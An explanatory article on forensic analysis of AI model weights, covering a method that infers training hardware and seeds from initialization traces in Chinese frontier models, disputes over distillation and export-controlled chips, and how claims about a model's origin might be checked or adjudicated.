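In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, used traces of the random weights that models start training with to work out which kind of chip had generated them. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, he asks whether Chinese developers had access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which require a US license for export to China. Although he was not looking for copied models, his method recovers part of a model's history from its published weights alone, and the same traces can link one model to another.

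A generator calculates these seemingly random starting weights from a number called the seed, and the same seed and settings always give the same weights. A chip fills a large table of weights by dividing the work among thousands of threads that run in parallel. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) compares the threads to writers who fill a row of boxes in turn, each from a fixed list of numbers. With 48 writers, the first writer's numbers go into boxes 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 writers they go into boxes 1, 41 and 81. The arrangement therefore depends on the number of threads, which depends on the chip.

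| Nvidia chips | Generation | Processor cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | Hopper | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | Blackwell | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | Blackwell | 152 | 311,296 |

Training changes most of the weights, but some keep almost exactly their starting values, such as those reserved for tokens that never occurred in the training text. The others remain weakly related to their starting values. DePue's group searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for those that best reproduced these traces, then tested each winning combination, unchanged, on weights left out of the search. The group also reproduced the match on physical Blackwell chips for two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

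A search this large always finds some impressive coincidences, as does a detector that compares every pair in a large class. The group measures a match in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average chance result. It expected the best chance match to reach about 8 sigma. That estimate is cautious, because if chance results follow the normal distribution, the best of 6 trillion should be a little above 7 sigma, and only about one search in 270 would produce an 8. For the six models that matched Blackwell, the strongest evidence ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test reached 20 sigma.

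The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent and several other Chinese companies matched Hopper rather than Blackwell, as did earlier models from the four companies in question. DeepSeek's switch from Hopper to Blackwell came between December 2024 and April 2026, Moonshot's between January and July 2026, MiniMax's between April and June, and Ant Group's between August and October.

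Coincidence is therefore a very poor explanation. However, high sigma values cannot rule out other hardware that produces the same arrangement. DePue's group confirmed that AMD's MI300X chip, which also needs a license for China, gives the same layouts when set to use 148 or 152 of its cores. Nvidia and AMD chips give slightly different results for one calculation. This difference mattered for 377 weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, of which 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, but the group considers AMD very unlikely for them because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way.

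### How far the Blackwell finding reaches

The group identified the chips that probably generated the starting weights, but a developer can generate the weights on one machine and train on others. DePue acknowledges this in his summary, although he lists six models that "read as Blackwell-trained" among his findings. The press mostly dropped the distinction, as in Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* banned Blackwell chips. The group also assumed that the same chips were used for both steps when it estimated the size of each training run. These estimates are very rough, ranging from 250 to 4,500 chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

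The weights also do not show where the chips were. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, points out in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that US rules restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it, so a customer in Shenzhen can legally log in to Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The news site The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek used thousands of chips that smugglers had taken apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that it seemed far-fetched. DePue's analysis cannot show whether the chips were smuggled or rented, and he does not claim that anyone broke the law.

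Early critics have questioned these inferences more than the matches themselves. Owen notes that the finding depends entirely on one recovered quantity, the number of threads, which the group has confirmed on physical chips for only two of the six models. Nobody had a reason to hide these traces before November 2026, because the method was not public. The method relies on developers leaving unused starting values in place and generating them in a standard way. Developers who want to avoid detection can now change both practices with little or no harm to the model, although the faint relationship in the trained weights might be harder to remove.

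The recovered seed may be more useful than the chip for investigating copying. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3, and DePue suggests that K3.1-Pro may be K3 with further training. *SeedPrints* (2025) uses a model's starting weights differently. These random weights make the model favor certain tokens even before training, and in tests on models built like Llama and Qwen, this bias remained measurable throughout training.

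A shared seed does not prove that two models have a common parent, though, because programmers often choose familiar seeds such as 42. Two companies that used the same seed, software, chip type and layer sizes could begin with identical weights without exchanging any files. The tests by Zhu and colleagues, which check whether two models started from independent random weights, could then indicate a connection even though nobody had copied anything.

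### Undeclared parents

Many companies want to know a model's ancestry without accusing anyone. In August 2026 the networking company Cisco published research on this problem. *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco's finding that a country-of-origin label can hide which models a product depends on and the behavior and security risks it has inherited from them. Prominent American developers build on Chinese open models, so a business that bans Chinese models may still be using one under an American name.

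In these cases, the developer usually has permission to use the parent model and no strong reason to disguise it. The ordinary tests should work well, because they were weakest against copiers who deliberately hid their work. A customer who sees only the model's replies can still be misled by choosing poor control models or by a seller who routes questions to different models.

### Accusations of distillation

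Distillation leaves none of the teacher's weights in the student, so accusers have mostly relied on records of who asked their models for what. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, citing evidence such as internet addresses and patterns in the requests. Outsiders cannot check such records. The records may show that a competitor collected replies on a large scale, but not how much those replies contributed to a particular model.

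The dispute over Kimi K3 centered on that second question. Moonshot released K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on July 17, 2026. Six days later, Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that a White House official had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips and of distilling American models to build it. The chief executive of Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips in China, disagreed. TechCrunch reported the same week that experts did not think K3 had become so good by exploiting Anthropic's Claude Fable.

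Moonshot had already answered the suspicion on July 21, when Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, told reporters that the improvement came from original changes to the model's architecture and that K3 was not a distilled copy of existing models. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported his remarks in *被马斯克视为“竞争对手”，月之暗面公开回应外界质疑* (2026). Both claims could be true even if K3's training data contained some replies from American models. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot in September.

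A watermark in the teacher model's replies could in principle provide evidence that both sides can test, but Anthropic did not announce one until August 2026, after K3's release. Even with a watermark, an accuser would have to give an examiner its secret key.

In the K3 dispute, public evidence has since appeared only for the chip accusation. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, had cited intelligence sources when he said that Moonshot had used banned chips. He had also said that the chips were in Thailand. DePue's analysis supports the claim that Moonshot had access to Blackwell chips, but it doesn't address where the chips were or the question of distillation.

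### Who decides

A university treats a high similarity score as a reason to investigate. The teacher reads both programs, checks whether the matching code came from a handout or textbook, and may ask the student to explain it. If the teacher still suspects copying, the student can usually respond before an official or committee decides. Alex Aiken warns that teachers must not rely on MOSS scores alone, which makes sense because universities have people with time to read a few dozen pairs.

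Yoon and colleagues reported a correlation and used it to make a charge of misconduct in the same document. They wrote that the core contributors to Pangu were probably aware of what they had done, which no statistic about weights can show. The classroom equivalent would be an accuser publishing a detector's score and a verdict together before the student had replied.

No standing body hears disputes over a model's origin. Mistral settled the miqu case because it owned the model and chose to confirm the leak. Volunteers and MiniCPM's developers assembled the evidence against Llama3-V in public, and the Llama3-V team conceded. The Pangu dispute ended with a denial. US officials can investigate the chips because they enforce export rules, but they are also a party to the argument over Chinese competition. A court could order both companies to hand over weights and training records and appoint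 an expert to compare them. That would work better between two companies in the same country than between an American developer and a Chinese one.

An accused developer could also help clear itself. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed Proof-of-Training-Data, a procedure by which a developer convinces an outside verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights. As part of it, the developer can commit to the random seed in advance. The procedure resembles the suggestion that students submit their edit history, because both let the examiner follow the work from its beginning instead of inferring its origin from the finished product.

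DePue's method suggests an easier, partial check. A developer who says it trained a model from scratch can reveal the random seed, and the examiner can check whether that seed reproduces the traces of initialization left in the weights. The match would have to extend through the attention layers. Otherwise, a developer could pass by copying another company's layers and reinitializing only the token embeddings, which is what Yoon and colleagues guessed Huawei had done with some of Pangu's tokens.
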